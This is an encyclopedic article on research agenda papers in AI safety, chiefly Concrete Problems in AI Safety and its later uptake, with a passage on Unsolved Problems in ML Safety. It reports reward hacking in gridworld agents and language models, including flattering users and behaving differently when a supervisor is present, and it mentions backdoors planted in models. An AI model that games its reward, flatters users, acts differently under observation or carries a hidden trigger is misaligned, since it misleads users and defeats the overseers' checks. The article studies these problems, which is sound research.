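# Research agenda papers without experiments in AI safety and their uptake in machine learning

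## What an agenda paper is and how machine learning judges papers

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues goals its designers did not intend. Much of the work is in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Some of the best-known papers in AI safety report no experiments. They list unsolved problems, give reasons for working on them and suggest how to begin. A paper whose main contribution is such a list is an agenda paper. The most prominent are *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Casper, Davies and colleagues. Reinforcement learning from human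 feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgements of its outputs.

Machine learning reviewers generally expect authors to support a contribution with measured results from experiments. This standard suits agenda papers poorly because they have no such results.

### Agenda papers and their neighbours

Three other kinds of paper can also do without new experiments. A survey, or review article, organises and assesses existing work. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), for example, brings together criticisms of AI testing from researchers in cybersecurity, linguistics, sociology, economics and other fields. A position paper argues for a view about what a field should do. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, for example, argued in 2025 that graph learning, the study of data in the form of networks, will lose relevance unless its researchers rethink the datasets they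 test their methods on. A theory paper proves mathematical results. The usual example is the Neural Tangent Kernel paper of 2018, in which Jacot and colleagues connected the training of neural networks to an older and better understood family of techniques. Its contribution is the proofs, which it illustrates with a few experiments.

An agenda paper has elements of all of these. It has to review earlier work to show that a problem is open, and argue that the problem deserves attention. A rough way to tell the types apart is to imagine a paper without its list of open problems. A survey would still be a useful account of a literature and a position paper would still have a thesis, but an agenda paper would no longer serve its purpose.

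The test does not settle every case. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, 2026) published a guide to help authors choose among its categories. Its organisers classed the graph learning paper as a position paper, partly because it offers an "agenda for the field". They put a paper on Bayesian deep learning in the same category, though they acknowledged that it is close to a review.

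The three prominent agendas also blur the line between agenda and survey. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) calls itself a "document" that aims to highlight problems "ready for experimentation today" and review the literature on them. Later readers have treated it as a survey, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes it as a taxonomy built on a body of 170 papers. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was posted as a position paper, but *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls it a "survey of the AI safety landscape". The journal that published the RLHF paper gave it a survey certificate. These labels had little practical effect when the papers came out, but they matter more now that conferences and repositories have separate rules for surveys and position papers.

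### How a conference reviews a paper

Machine learning researchers publish much of their most prestigious work at conferences, which review thousands of papers at once on a fixed calendar. The 2026 reviewer guide for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) sets out a typical sequence. Authors submitted full papers by 24 September 2025. Reviewers, some of whom had also submitted papers, bid for the papers they wanted to read and had until 1 November to write their reviews. Authors saw the reviews on 11 November and could answer objections and revise their papers during a discussion that ran until 3 December. Each reviewer then recommended acceptance or rejection to an area chair, a researcher who oversees a group of submissions. At NeurIPS, area chairs and senior area chairs make the first decisions together, and they rarely overrule reviewers who all agree.

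Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* list 19,814 submissions, of which the conference accepted 5,340, or 27%. Accepted papers had an average score of 5.39 and rejected papers 3.96, a gap of 1.43 points on a scale that runs up to 10. If one of four reviewers lowers their score by four points, the average falls by one point, so a single reviewer who objects to the lack of experiments can considerably reduce a paper's chance of acceptance.

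The two sample reviews that ICLR presents as good practice show most clearly what reviewers want to see. The first reviewer leans towards accepting a paper on a new reinforcement learning algorithm, but asks for graphs of its performance with and without the authors' improvements, in more than one test environment, and for a comparison of its running time with that of two established algorithms. The second reviewer recommends rejection, lists eleven questions about how the authors ran their experiments, objects that most of the results lack statistical significance, and suspects that the authors had not properly tuned the older method they claimed to beat.

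An example shows what such requests are for. Suppose a team has a new way to train a program that reads road signs in fog. The method has two parts, adding artificial fog to the training photographs and repeating the photographs that the program misreads. To test it, the team needs a benchmark, which is a fixed task and score that researchers use to compare methods. Here the task is to read the signs in 10,000 foggy photographs, and the score is the percentage of signs read correctly. The team also needs a baseline, which is an existing or simple method to compare with the new one. Ordinary training can serve as the baseline, and it scores 81%, while the new method scores 88%.

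A reviewer will now ask where the seven points came from. The team answers with an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. The score is 87% without the repeated photographs and 82% without the artificial fog, so nearly all of the gain comes from the fog. The reviewer may then ask the team to train the program several more times, in case the one point that the repeated photographs seem to add is luck.

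Now suppose that the same team submits a list of eight unsolved problems in reading road signs in bad weather. The list contains no system to test, so it has no benchmark score and cannot beat a baseline. An ablation would be meaningless, because removing a problem from the list would not change any result. Questions about tuning, repeated runs and statistical significance do not apply either.

Some of the questions ICLR asks its reviewers still apply to an agenda paper: what problem the paper tackles, whether its approach is motivated and placed in the literature, whether it supports its claims, and whether it is significant. An agenda paper can do well on the first two. Reviewers largely have to forecast its significance, which depends on what other people do with its list of problems. The question about claims is the hardest, because the authors claim that each problem is real, unsolved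 and open to progress, and must support this with examples, citations and argument. In ICLR's sample rejection, the reviewer complained that the authors had never shown their problem to exist, and wanted an experiment that would show it. The reviewer also refused to accept one of the papers they cited as evidence, because it had appeared only at a workshop and ICLR had rejected the conference version. The rejected submission was about a method for a single problem, and an agenda paper that lists eight problems could draw the same complaint about each.

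### Where the demand for experiments came from

Computer scientists did not always judge AI research this way. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, traced the change from 1956 to 2021. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, read archives and old conference papers, and analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018.

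Their account is based on a distinction between two ways of judging science. In "organic" evaluation, researchers weigh a claim by many standards at once, through peer review and then over years of using or ignoring it. In "formal" evaluation, a central body fixes one measure and ranks everyone by it. Early AI research had little of either. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the main American funder, gave a few elite groups large grants with few conditions, and rival schools could not settle their disputes. By the late 1980s, results had fallen short of the promises and the funding had run out.

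In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed that teams compete for the highest accuracy on recordings they had not seen before. The winner would get the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987 between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical model from the company BBN. The statistical model won narrowly, to general surprise, and won decisively a year later against a larger field. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", and after years of debate, a crude accuracy score settled the argument.

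The practice then spread well beyond DARPA. David Aha, then a graduate student, set up a public repository of datasets at the University of California, Irvine, and according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), using datasets as benchmarks became central to applied machine learning for decades. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four components of the standard form: a prediction task, a dataset with separate portions for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. For years MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was the standard test for new techniques. Koch and Peterson conclude that the major venues eventually stopped requiring theoretical novelty and instead required a state-of-the-art result, meaning the best score so far on some benchmark, though such a result never guaranteed acceptance.

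That conclusion goes somewhat further than their numbers. The analysis counted how many of 90,000 papers dealt with each of five approaches to AI. Deep learning, the use of large neural networks, took off in 2013 while work on the others stayed flat. The analysis has no data on what reviewers asked for or rejected. The evidence for the change in standards comes from the interviews and the historical record, and ICLR, for one, now tells its reviewers that falling short of the state of the art is not by itself grounds for rejection. The history does explain why a score came to carry such authority. It also places agenda papers on the organic side of the divide, since nobody can tell whether a list of problems was good until other researchers have spent some years on it.

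Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, looked more directly at how authors present their work. They took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and marked every sentence that presented some quality as a merit of the work, more than 3,500 sentences in total. The most common merit was performance, which appeared in 96% of the papers, followed by generalization, the ability to do well on new data or tasks (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%).

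The novelty was nearly always a new method or theorem. Birhane and colleagues found that very few authors presented a new philosophical argument or synthesis as the merit of their paper, and those are the merits an agenda paper has to offer. Authors mentioned no societal need in 68% of the papers and no possible harm in 98%. Someone who wanted to justify a list of safety problems by the damage they might cause had hardly any examples to follow among the field's most successful papers.

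Pairs of annotators agreed on 87% of their sentence-level judgements, but only moderately on which values a whole paper expressed (a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). A gap of a few points between two values therefore means little, but annotator disagreement is unlikely to explain why some values are nearly absent. The sample is a more serious limit. It includes no rejected or uncited papers, so it shows how successful authors described their work. Birhane and colleagues reason that authors write to win over reviewers, so the text should reveal what reviewers reward. This is plausible but still an inference.

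### Proof in place of measurement

The demand for experiments has never applied to the whole field. NeurIPS tells its 2026 reviewers that theory papers may stand on their own and should not be penalised for lacking experiments. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) accepts either experiments or theoretical analysis as support for a paper's claims. The papers NeurIPS recommends to authors as examples include one from 2017 in which Kleinberg and colleagues proved, without using a dataset, that a risk score cannot in general satisfy several definitions of fairness at once. At times researchers have instead faced pressure to provide theory. When Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted a NeurIPS award in 2017 for a ten-year-old paper, they recalled, as Koch and Peterson report, a "rigor police" that had held them to their mathematical bounds.

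So reviewers insist on a result they can check, which can be a proof as well as a measurement. *Position* (2026), which argues that ideas should be the centre of machine learning research, complains that the field judges work by benchmark numbers or formal guarantees. Agenda papers have neither. They also seem a poor fit for "Concept & Feasibility", a NeurIPS category for ideas too large to validate in one paper. NeurIPS requires strong support for the claims in such a paper and wants evaluations that point to its wider significance, and both of the examples it gives are new methods with experiments.

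### Routes to readers

Researchers can also publish outside a main conference track, in a journal or at a workshop. A journal reviews papers outside the conference calendar, and its editors can ask for a revised version instead of deciding in one round. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which published the RLHF agenda, judges papers on whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. Journal papers can also reach a conference audience. NeurIPS has chosen 88 for its December 2026 meeting, 64 of them from TMLR. A workshop is a one- or two-day meeting attached to a conference, with lighter review and often no formal proceedings. Authors can present ideas there that are unfinished or only partly supported.

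A preprint is a paper made public before or without peer review, in this field usually on the online repository arXiv. It can reach readers within days, but it does not count as a reviewed publication, and ICLR excuses authors for not knowing about work that exists only on arXiv. For most of the past decade, researchers could post agenda papers there without a reviewer's approval, but arXiv has since tightened its rule for surveys and position papers in computer science.

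## Concrete Problems in AI Safety (2016): a preprint that proposed experiments

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared on arXiv as a preprint on 21 June 2016 and was revised in July. No conference or journal seems to have published it, and Google's publication page for the paper lists only arXiv. It is unknown whether reviewers would have accepted it without results.

### Authors and release

The paper has six authors. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Amodei and Olah contributed equally to the paper. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford University, Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI, which was then less than a year old. Amodei moved to OpenAI that summer.

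Three organisations promoted the paper within two days. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) credited Google Brain researchers with leading the work and said that some of the problems were already starting to appear in OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for learning programs. Olah (2016) wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, on Google's research blog, that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that researchers needed to ground it in real machine learning. He described the five problems as minor at the time but important for future systems.

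Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, wrote the third announcement, a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know whether researchers could make progress on the risks of advanced AI, and as a guide to the research his organisation would be most excited to fund. He disclosed that four of the six authors were friends and technical advisors of the organisation. The authors also thank Karnofsky in the paper for helpful discussions. Given these ties, his post is not an independent judgement of the paper, but it is good evidence that money was available for this kind of work.

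In *Transcript*, Conn (2016) recorded an August conversation between Amodei and Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks. Amodei called *Concrete Problems* "more kind of an agenda paper" and said its authors planned to follow it with papers on real systems. He had found the existing research scattered across largely unrelated parts of machine learning. Writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned about machines far more capable than any that existed, but Amodei wanted to discuss systems that people were building or would soon build.

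"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" got a warmer reception than Amodei had expected. Even Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic about long-term AI risk, had told a reporter that "these are the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought that doubters had mostly objected to vagueness, and that the paper won them over by posing each problem so that a researcher could "sit down and write a paper on it". He was not a neutral judge of his own paper, but his explanation fits its structure.

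### Five problems and a cleaning robot

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. Much of the paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The paper sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrates each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

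The designers may have given the robot the wrong objective. Suppose they reward it for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The reward takes no account of the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over if that is quicker. This is a negative side effect. The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they would have to think of every other object in the building as well.

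"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" therefore looks for a general penalty on change, and acknowledges that one is hard to define. If the penalty depends on how far the room has moved from its original state, the robot will also resist changes that other people make. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing, but a robot that stops acting while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident. A third idea is to penalise the robot's potential influence, measured by how much its choice of actions could determine what happens next. On this measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the robot can only press it or not. The robot might also break the vase to remove its own ability to break it later.

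A wrong objective can also lead to reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose. A robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess can close its eyes. If the designers reward the use of bleach because good cleaning uses a lot of it, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. The paper lists six sources of such loopholes and ten possible defences. One defence is a trip wire, a loophole that the designers leave open on purpose and monitor. A sufficiently capable agent might recognise and avoid it.

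In other cases the designers know the right objective, but checking it often is impractical. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones. It could get this right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but that would interrupt them too often. The authors call this problem scalable oversight. They suggest studying it through a variant of reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its reward in only a small share of episodes, while the researchers judge it on all of them.

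Even when the objective is right and easy to check, harm may come from learning. One such problem is safe exploration. A robot that experiments with mopping strategies, for example, should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but such rules only work if the engineers know every danger in advance. The last problem, distributional shift, arises when conditions differ from those in training. A robot that learned to clean factory floors may use chemicals that are too harsh for an office. The authors want systems that perform well in new conditions, or at least recognise when they are performing badly. Many existing methods assume that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same in the new setting. Nobody can test that assumption without correct answers from the new setting, so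 a system that relies on it may fail without anyone noticing.

### The proposed experiments

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" ends its discussion of each problem with a paragraph headed "Potential Experiments", to support its claim that researchers could start experiments immediately.

| Problem | First experiment | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | A toy room with a simple goal, such as moving a block, and many vases in a new random layout every episode | Real environments, then entirely new applications |
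| Reward hacking | Worlds that contain a natural "delusion box", a way for the agent to distort its own perception | Strategies that resist many different delusion boxes |
| Scalable oversight | Balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward shown in a random 10% of episodes | Atari games with a few requested rewards, then robots with rewards from a person |
| Safe exploration | A set of toy worlds with catastrophes that a clever agent could predict | One system that avoids the catastrophes in every world |
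| Distributional shift | A speech recogniser that knows when it is uncertain about noisy or accented speech | One method that estimates its own accuracy on many kinds of task |

In its proposed experiments, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* puts the problems in terms that machine learning reviewers already use. For scalable oversight, it names a baseline, which is to ignore every episode without a visible reward and train on the rest. A new method should learn faster than that, ideally almost as fast as if it saw every reward. For speech, it specifies training on a standard dataset and requires that the system lose no accuracy on that dataset. Another researcher could carry out one of the proposals and submit a conventional paper with a benchmark, a baseline and a score.

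### From the room of vases to gridworlds

The side-effects proposal has a documented successor. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned eight safety problems into nine small test worlds. The researchers worked at DeepMind, Google's other AI laboratory, and wanted to give safety research a shared test like MNIST in image recognition. Each world is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, on which an agent moves one cell at a time. In most of these worlds, the agent loses one point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. The agent learns from this visible reward. A hidden score, called the performance function, measures how well the agent does what the researchers actually want.

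In the side-effects world, a box replaces the vase and blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box but not pull it. On the short route, it pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out. On the longer route, it pushes the box sideways and can later push it back. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the worlds, the short route earns 45 points of visible reward but only 35 on the hidden score, which deducts 10 points for leaving the box in a corner. The longer route earns 43 on both. An agent that maximises visible reward therefore takes the short route, gaining two points of visible reward but losing eight on the score its designers care about.

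Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. They repeated the training 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to collect the visible reward and ignored whether the box could be moved back. The team had expected this because neither algorithm has any means of dealing with side effects. Their experiment shows that the problem exists, whereas "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed testing a remedy, by checking whether an agent penalized for change would learn to avoid the vases.

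The box world is also simpler than the room in the proposal. It has one box in a fixed position, while *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called for a new obstacle course every episode so that the agent could not memorise the answer. Leike and colleagues acknowledged this risk and wrote that agents fitted to their particular worlds would not count as progress. They also criticised the proposed remedy of penalising side effects. If the penalty compares the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, and doing nothing would have ended badly, the agent has a reason to finish its task and then restore the bad outcome.

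Wainwright and Eckersley came closer to the random obstacle course with *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which is built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die according to the number of living neighbours. A computer generates the levels, and each level offers many ways to do damage. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), which tests a method on SafeLife, contrasts this with the gridworlds, whose few preset levels each have one immediate side effect. In SafeLife, a small disturbance can spread long after the agent has stopped. As *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains, the software therefore keeps the simulation running after each episode and averages its state over a series of steps before calculating the damage.

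The evidence that the agenda influenced this work varies from case to case, but it is explicit for the box world. Leike and colleagues credit the 2016 paper with the problem, borrow its example of a robot that moves a box past a vase, and discuss its proposed penalties one by one. Three of the group, Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, had commented on the agenda before its release. Leike and colleagues credit most of their other worlds to different sources. The tomato world, in which an agent can put a bucket over its head and see every plant as watered, closely resembles the delusion box experiment. But they trace the idea to a 2011 paper by Ring and Orseau, which the agenda also cites, and the world itself to a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord.

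The link to the SARL paper is even weaker. SARL trains a separate safety agent on SafeLife's side-effect signal so that what the agent learns can carry over to other tasks. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had suggested much the same separation, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. The resemblance is close, but other researchers could easily have reached the idea from existing work on transferring skills between tasks.

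The topics also appeared at a conference workshop, which Krakovna (2019), one of its organisers, describes in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*. Its topics included reward hacking, side effects and safe exploration. The organisers grouped these under specification and robustness, the two categories of the gridworlds paper, and added a third category, assurance. By then a newcomer could learn about the agenda's problems without reading the 2016 paper.

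### From Atari scores to human preferences

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed a sequence of experiments on scalable oversight. Researchers would start with balancing a pole on a cart, then move to Atari games, where the agent might ask to see its reward at a few useful moments, such as when an enemy ship blows up in Space Invaders. If this worked well enough, a person could supply the rewards directly, perhaps for a walking robot.

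A year later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without showing them the true reward. The method is an early form of RLHF. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network learns to assign rewards that fit these choices. The agent trains on the predicted rewards, and its new behaviour supplies clips for the next round of comparisons.

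To learn from the choices, the network needs a rule that connects rewards to preferences. If R(A) and R(B) are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

If clip A has a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the formula gives a probability of about 73% that the person prefers A. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities fit the person's answers. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

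The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward function.

Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human answers beat agents trained by a comparable method on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Q*bert, the agents trained on human answers never got past the first level. In Space Invaders, the example in the 2016 proposal, the agents improved a lot but did not match conventional training, even when a computer gave perfectly consistent answers. The results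 with real people come from one run per task, so small differences mean little.

Two of the ablations bear directly on the agenda. In both, a computer that knew the true reward compared the clips in place of a person. Concrete Problems in AI Safety had described letting the agent choose which rewards to see as the most interesting option. Christiano and colleagues tried a version of this by asking about the clips on which several reward networks disagreed, and found that on some tasks it did worse than asking about clips chosen at random. In the other ablation, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. An agent playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. They cite the agenda when they describe this small case of reward hacking.

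The experiment follows the proposal closely. It uses Atari games, simulated robots and human feedback, although people compared clips instead of handing out rewards. However, the paper does not describe the work as carrying out the agenda. It cites the agenda for the general worry that AI systems may pursue the wrong objectives, and again for the odd behaviour in Pong. It traces its method to earlier work on learning from preferences by Akrour, Wilson and their colleagues.

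The two papers also share two authors, Christiano and Amodei. The agenda's discussion of scalable oversight draws heavily on an informal essay that one of its authors had already published on the blog where Christiano wrote about AI control. Amodei had announced follow-up papers in August 2016. Most likely, Christiano and Amodei described a line of research in 2016 and then pursued it themselves, and they might well have pursued it without the agenda. The gridworlds are better evidence that the list prompted other people to act, although some of those people had helped to improve it.

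### Proposals with fewer takers

The remaining proposals were less successful in their original form. OpenAI Gym added some of the simplest tests. Leike and colleagues noted in 2017 that it contained a few safety tasks, including some on scalable oversight, all in the cart-pole environment. They left scalable oversight out of their own collection because it was hard to express as a gridworld.

Safe exploration, the most studied of the five problems according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, did get the shared tests the paper called for. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists as benchmarks AI Safety Gridworlds and Safety Gym, in which simulated robots steer towards a goal and avoid unsafe areas. But researchers had worked on the problem for years before the agenda, so the new benchmarks are weak evidence of its influence.

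The proposed speech recogniser that estimates its own uncertainty seems to have inspired no well-known safety benchmark. Leike and colleagues instead tested distributional shift with a lake of lava whose edge moves by one cell after training. Both of their algorithms failed, averaging scores of -72.5 and -78.5. The more ambitious delusion box, in which an agent in a detailed physics simulation might learn to bend the light around it, also appears never to have been built.

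### Reward hacking ten years later

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* illustrated reward hacking with thought experiments, video game glitches and a few oddities, such as an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead picked up radio signals from a nearby computer. Reward hacking has since become common in commercial systems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) summarises the recent evidence. Models trained with RLHF exploit flaws in the learned reward, as when OpenAI's chat models flattered their users, and models trained to reason through problems find subtler exploits. Researchers have discovered most of these cases after the fact, in large proprietary models that outsiders cannot retrain. Çağatan and Zhao argue that the field still lacks controlled environments in which to produce reward hacking on demand, although the 2016 agenda had called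 for experiments of this kind.

They therefore rewrote the 2017 gridworlds as text. They gave four language models the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves, but did not describe the goal or the rewards. In the tomato world, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on visible reward and 3.41 on the hidden score. In another world, stepping on a certain tile brings a visible punishment only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on visible reward there and 13.39 on the hidden score.

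In the box world, the models' visible rewards exceeded their hidden scores by 6.4 to 9.5 points on average. If the text version keeps the original penalties, a model can lose at most 10 points per episode, so every model must have left the box in a bad position in well over half of its episodes. Çağatan and Zhao give this result little emphasis, but it comes close to answering the question that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* raised with its vase example, which was whether an agent would leave things intact without being told to.

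Some of their examples are less convincing than others. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two cells instead of sailing round the track. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploit, but a Qwen model that completed its laps earned more visible reward (24.07 against 9.43) and a higher hidden score, so GPT-5-mini's strategy was simply poor. Missing information can also lower scores. Another Qwen model's hidden score rose from -9.06 to 21.96 once the researchers told it to complete laps. One model scored highly for not resisting a shutdown, but its written reasoning shows that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

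Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. Training reliably raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it. Larger models, different prompts and several changes to the training method made no real difference. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that a model which already plays fairly well soon finds a rewarding routine and stops looking for a safer one. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had warned that an agent is unlikely to stop once it has found an easy way to get high reward. The largest models had few repeated runs, and the worlds are tiny, so the experiments are better evidence of how reward hacking arises than of how often it occurs in practice.

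### The criticism from real accidents

The best-known criticism of the agenda concerns its choice of problems. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at the AI Now Institute in New York, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* for a workshop, held at ICLR according to a library record. The paper's most recent references date from 2020, but it reached arXiv only in January 2024. They took three of the agenda's five problems, found real failures that seemed to fit each one, and asked whether the agenda's vocabulary explained what had gone wrong.

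For safe exploration, they chose two fatal car crashes. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman crossing the road. The car's software had failed to identify her, and the operator was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such crashes in the United States, found that Uber's managers could already review the operators' behaviour but rarely did so. It attributed this poor supervision to the company's "inadequate safety culture".

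The other crash happened in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, a property AI safety researchers call safe interruptibility, but he did nothing. Investigators listed overreliance on automation among the key causes. Testing in a gridworld whether an agent resists interruption can't show whether a person will be alert enough to interrupt it.

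Raji and Dobbe illustrate side effects with the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Subscribers sued over the exposure of their private records, and Netflix cancelled a contest after the lawsuit. Raji and Dobbe argue that such harm comes from a company's choices about whose interests count, and that the agenda assumes that designers have good intentions. They also point to harms that occur before a model makes any decision, such as the collection of millions of faces to train facial recognition and the poor pay of the people who label data.

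For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe discuss a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson. A Houston hospital spent $62 million on the project over five years. Privacy laws prevented the use of patient records, so the system learned from official guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. It also could not adapt when regulators approved a new drug in 2018 on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Raji and Dobbe attribute the project's end to these failings, but their source for the closure dates from 2017, so the problem with the new drug cannot have contributed.

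They conclude that AI safety researchers should study mistakes in engineering practice as well as flaws in theory, draw their problems from real cases, and involve the people a system affects. They think researchers focus too much on what the developer controls, such as the reward function and training conditions.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" answers part of this criticism. It limits itself to accidents, but it lists privacy, fairness, security and policy as related fields and strongly supports work on them. It also says that a technical remedy for side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about how each system might fail. It describes side effects as a stand-in for harm to other people's interests, so it does not leave those people out entirely. Some of the cases also fit the problems poorly. Safe exploration concerns an agent that tries uncertain actions to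 learn from them, and neither crash report describes a car doing that. Netflix's release of data was a decision by the company, not the behaviour of a learning system.

Even under a narrower definition, the two crashes are a problem for the agenda's classification. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" claimed to address accidents in real-world systems and sorted them by where the technical design goes wrong. In both crashes the software failed, but investigators put much of the blame on how people had used the safeguards around it. Better algorithms might have saved the victims, and so might managers who checked on their operators, but the classification covers only the algorithms. Raji and Dobbe called their paper an initial investigation, and its four hand-picked cases cannot show how common such failures are.

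Their objection also applies to the feature that made the agenda attractive to machine learning researchers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* chose problems that were ready for experiments, and later researchers narrowed the list to those they could test in small gridworlds, which excluded matters such as a company's safety culture. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) later made a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons from earlier technological disasters, recommends senior posts for safety staff, rewards for employees who look for faults, and critical reviews after near misses. Researchers could study such measures by comparing how companies behave and what accidents they have, but not by training an agent in a toy environment.

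## Unsolved Problems in ML Safety (2021): an agenda written for machine learning researchers

Five years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, two of its authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, wrote a successor with Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Nicholas Carlini of Google, who was known for breaking other researchers' defences against attacks on neural networks. The four posted *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* on arXiv in September 2021 with the note "Position Paper", and revised it several times up to June 2022. Like its predecessor, it seems never to have appeared in a journal or conference proceedings.

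The paper defines machine learning (ML) safety as research that aims to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme events.

Hendrycks and his co-authors first argue that ML safety research should not wait. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense that found about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in development. They add that the internet began as an academic tool without security in mind, and that decades of patches have not fully repaired it. They also don't expect competing companies to solve the problem alone. Boeing cut corners on the 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors, and two crashes killed 346 people. None of these cases involved machine learning, so the argument depends on how well the analogies apply.

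### Twelve problems in four areas

The appendix divides the paper's four areas into twelve problems.

| Area | Problems | One suggested task |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Rare and extreme events; adversarial attacks | Build tests with unusual events that challenge even people |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection; honest and calibrated outputs; hidden functions | Plant a hidden function in a model and check that a detector finds it |
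| Alignment | Value learning; turning values into action; proxy gaming; value clarification; unintended consequences | Search a learned reward function for loopholes |
| Systemic safety | Cybersecurity; better decisions by institutions | Forecast past events with a model that has seen only earlier data |

Robustness concerns how a system performs in conditions it does not ordinarily encounter. A driverless car has to recognise a tilted or half-hidden stop sign, but it should ignore one printed on a shirt.

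Monitoring helps the people who operate a system know when to trust it, which is easier if its predictions are calibrated. When a calibrated system predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those occasions. Operators also need to know what a system can do, which even its designers may not know. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gained the ability to do arithmetic as it grew larger, although nobody had explicitly trained it to. A model may also contain a backdoor, which an attacker plants during training so that the model misbehaves only on a secret cue. A face recognition system with a backdoor might admit anyone who wears a particular piece of jewellery.

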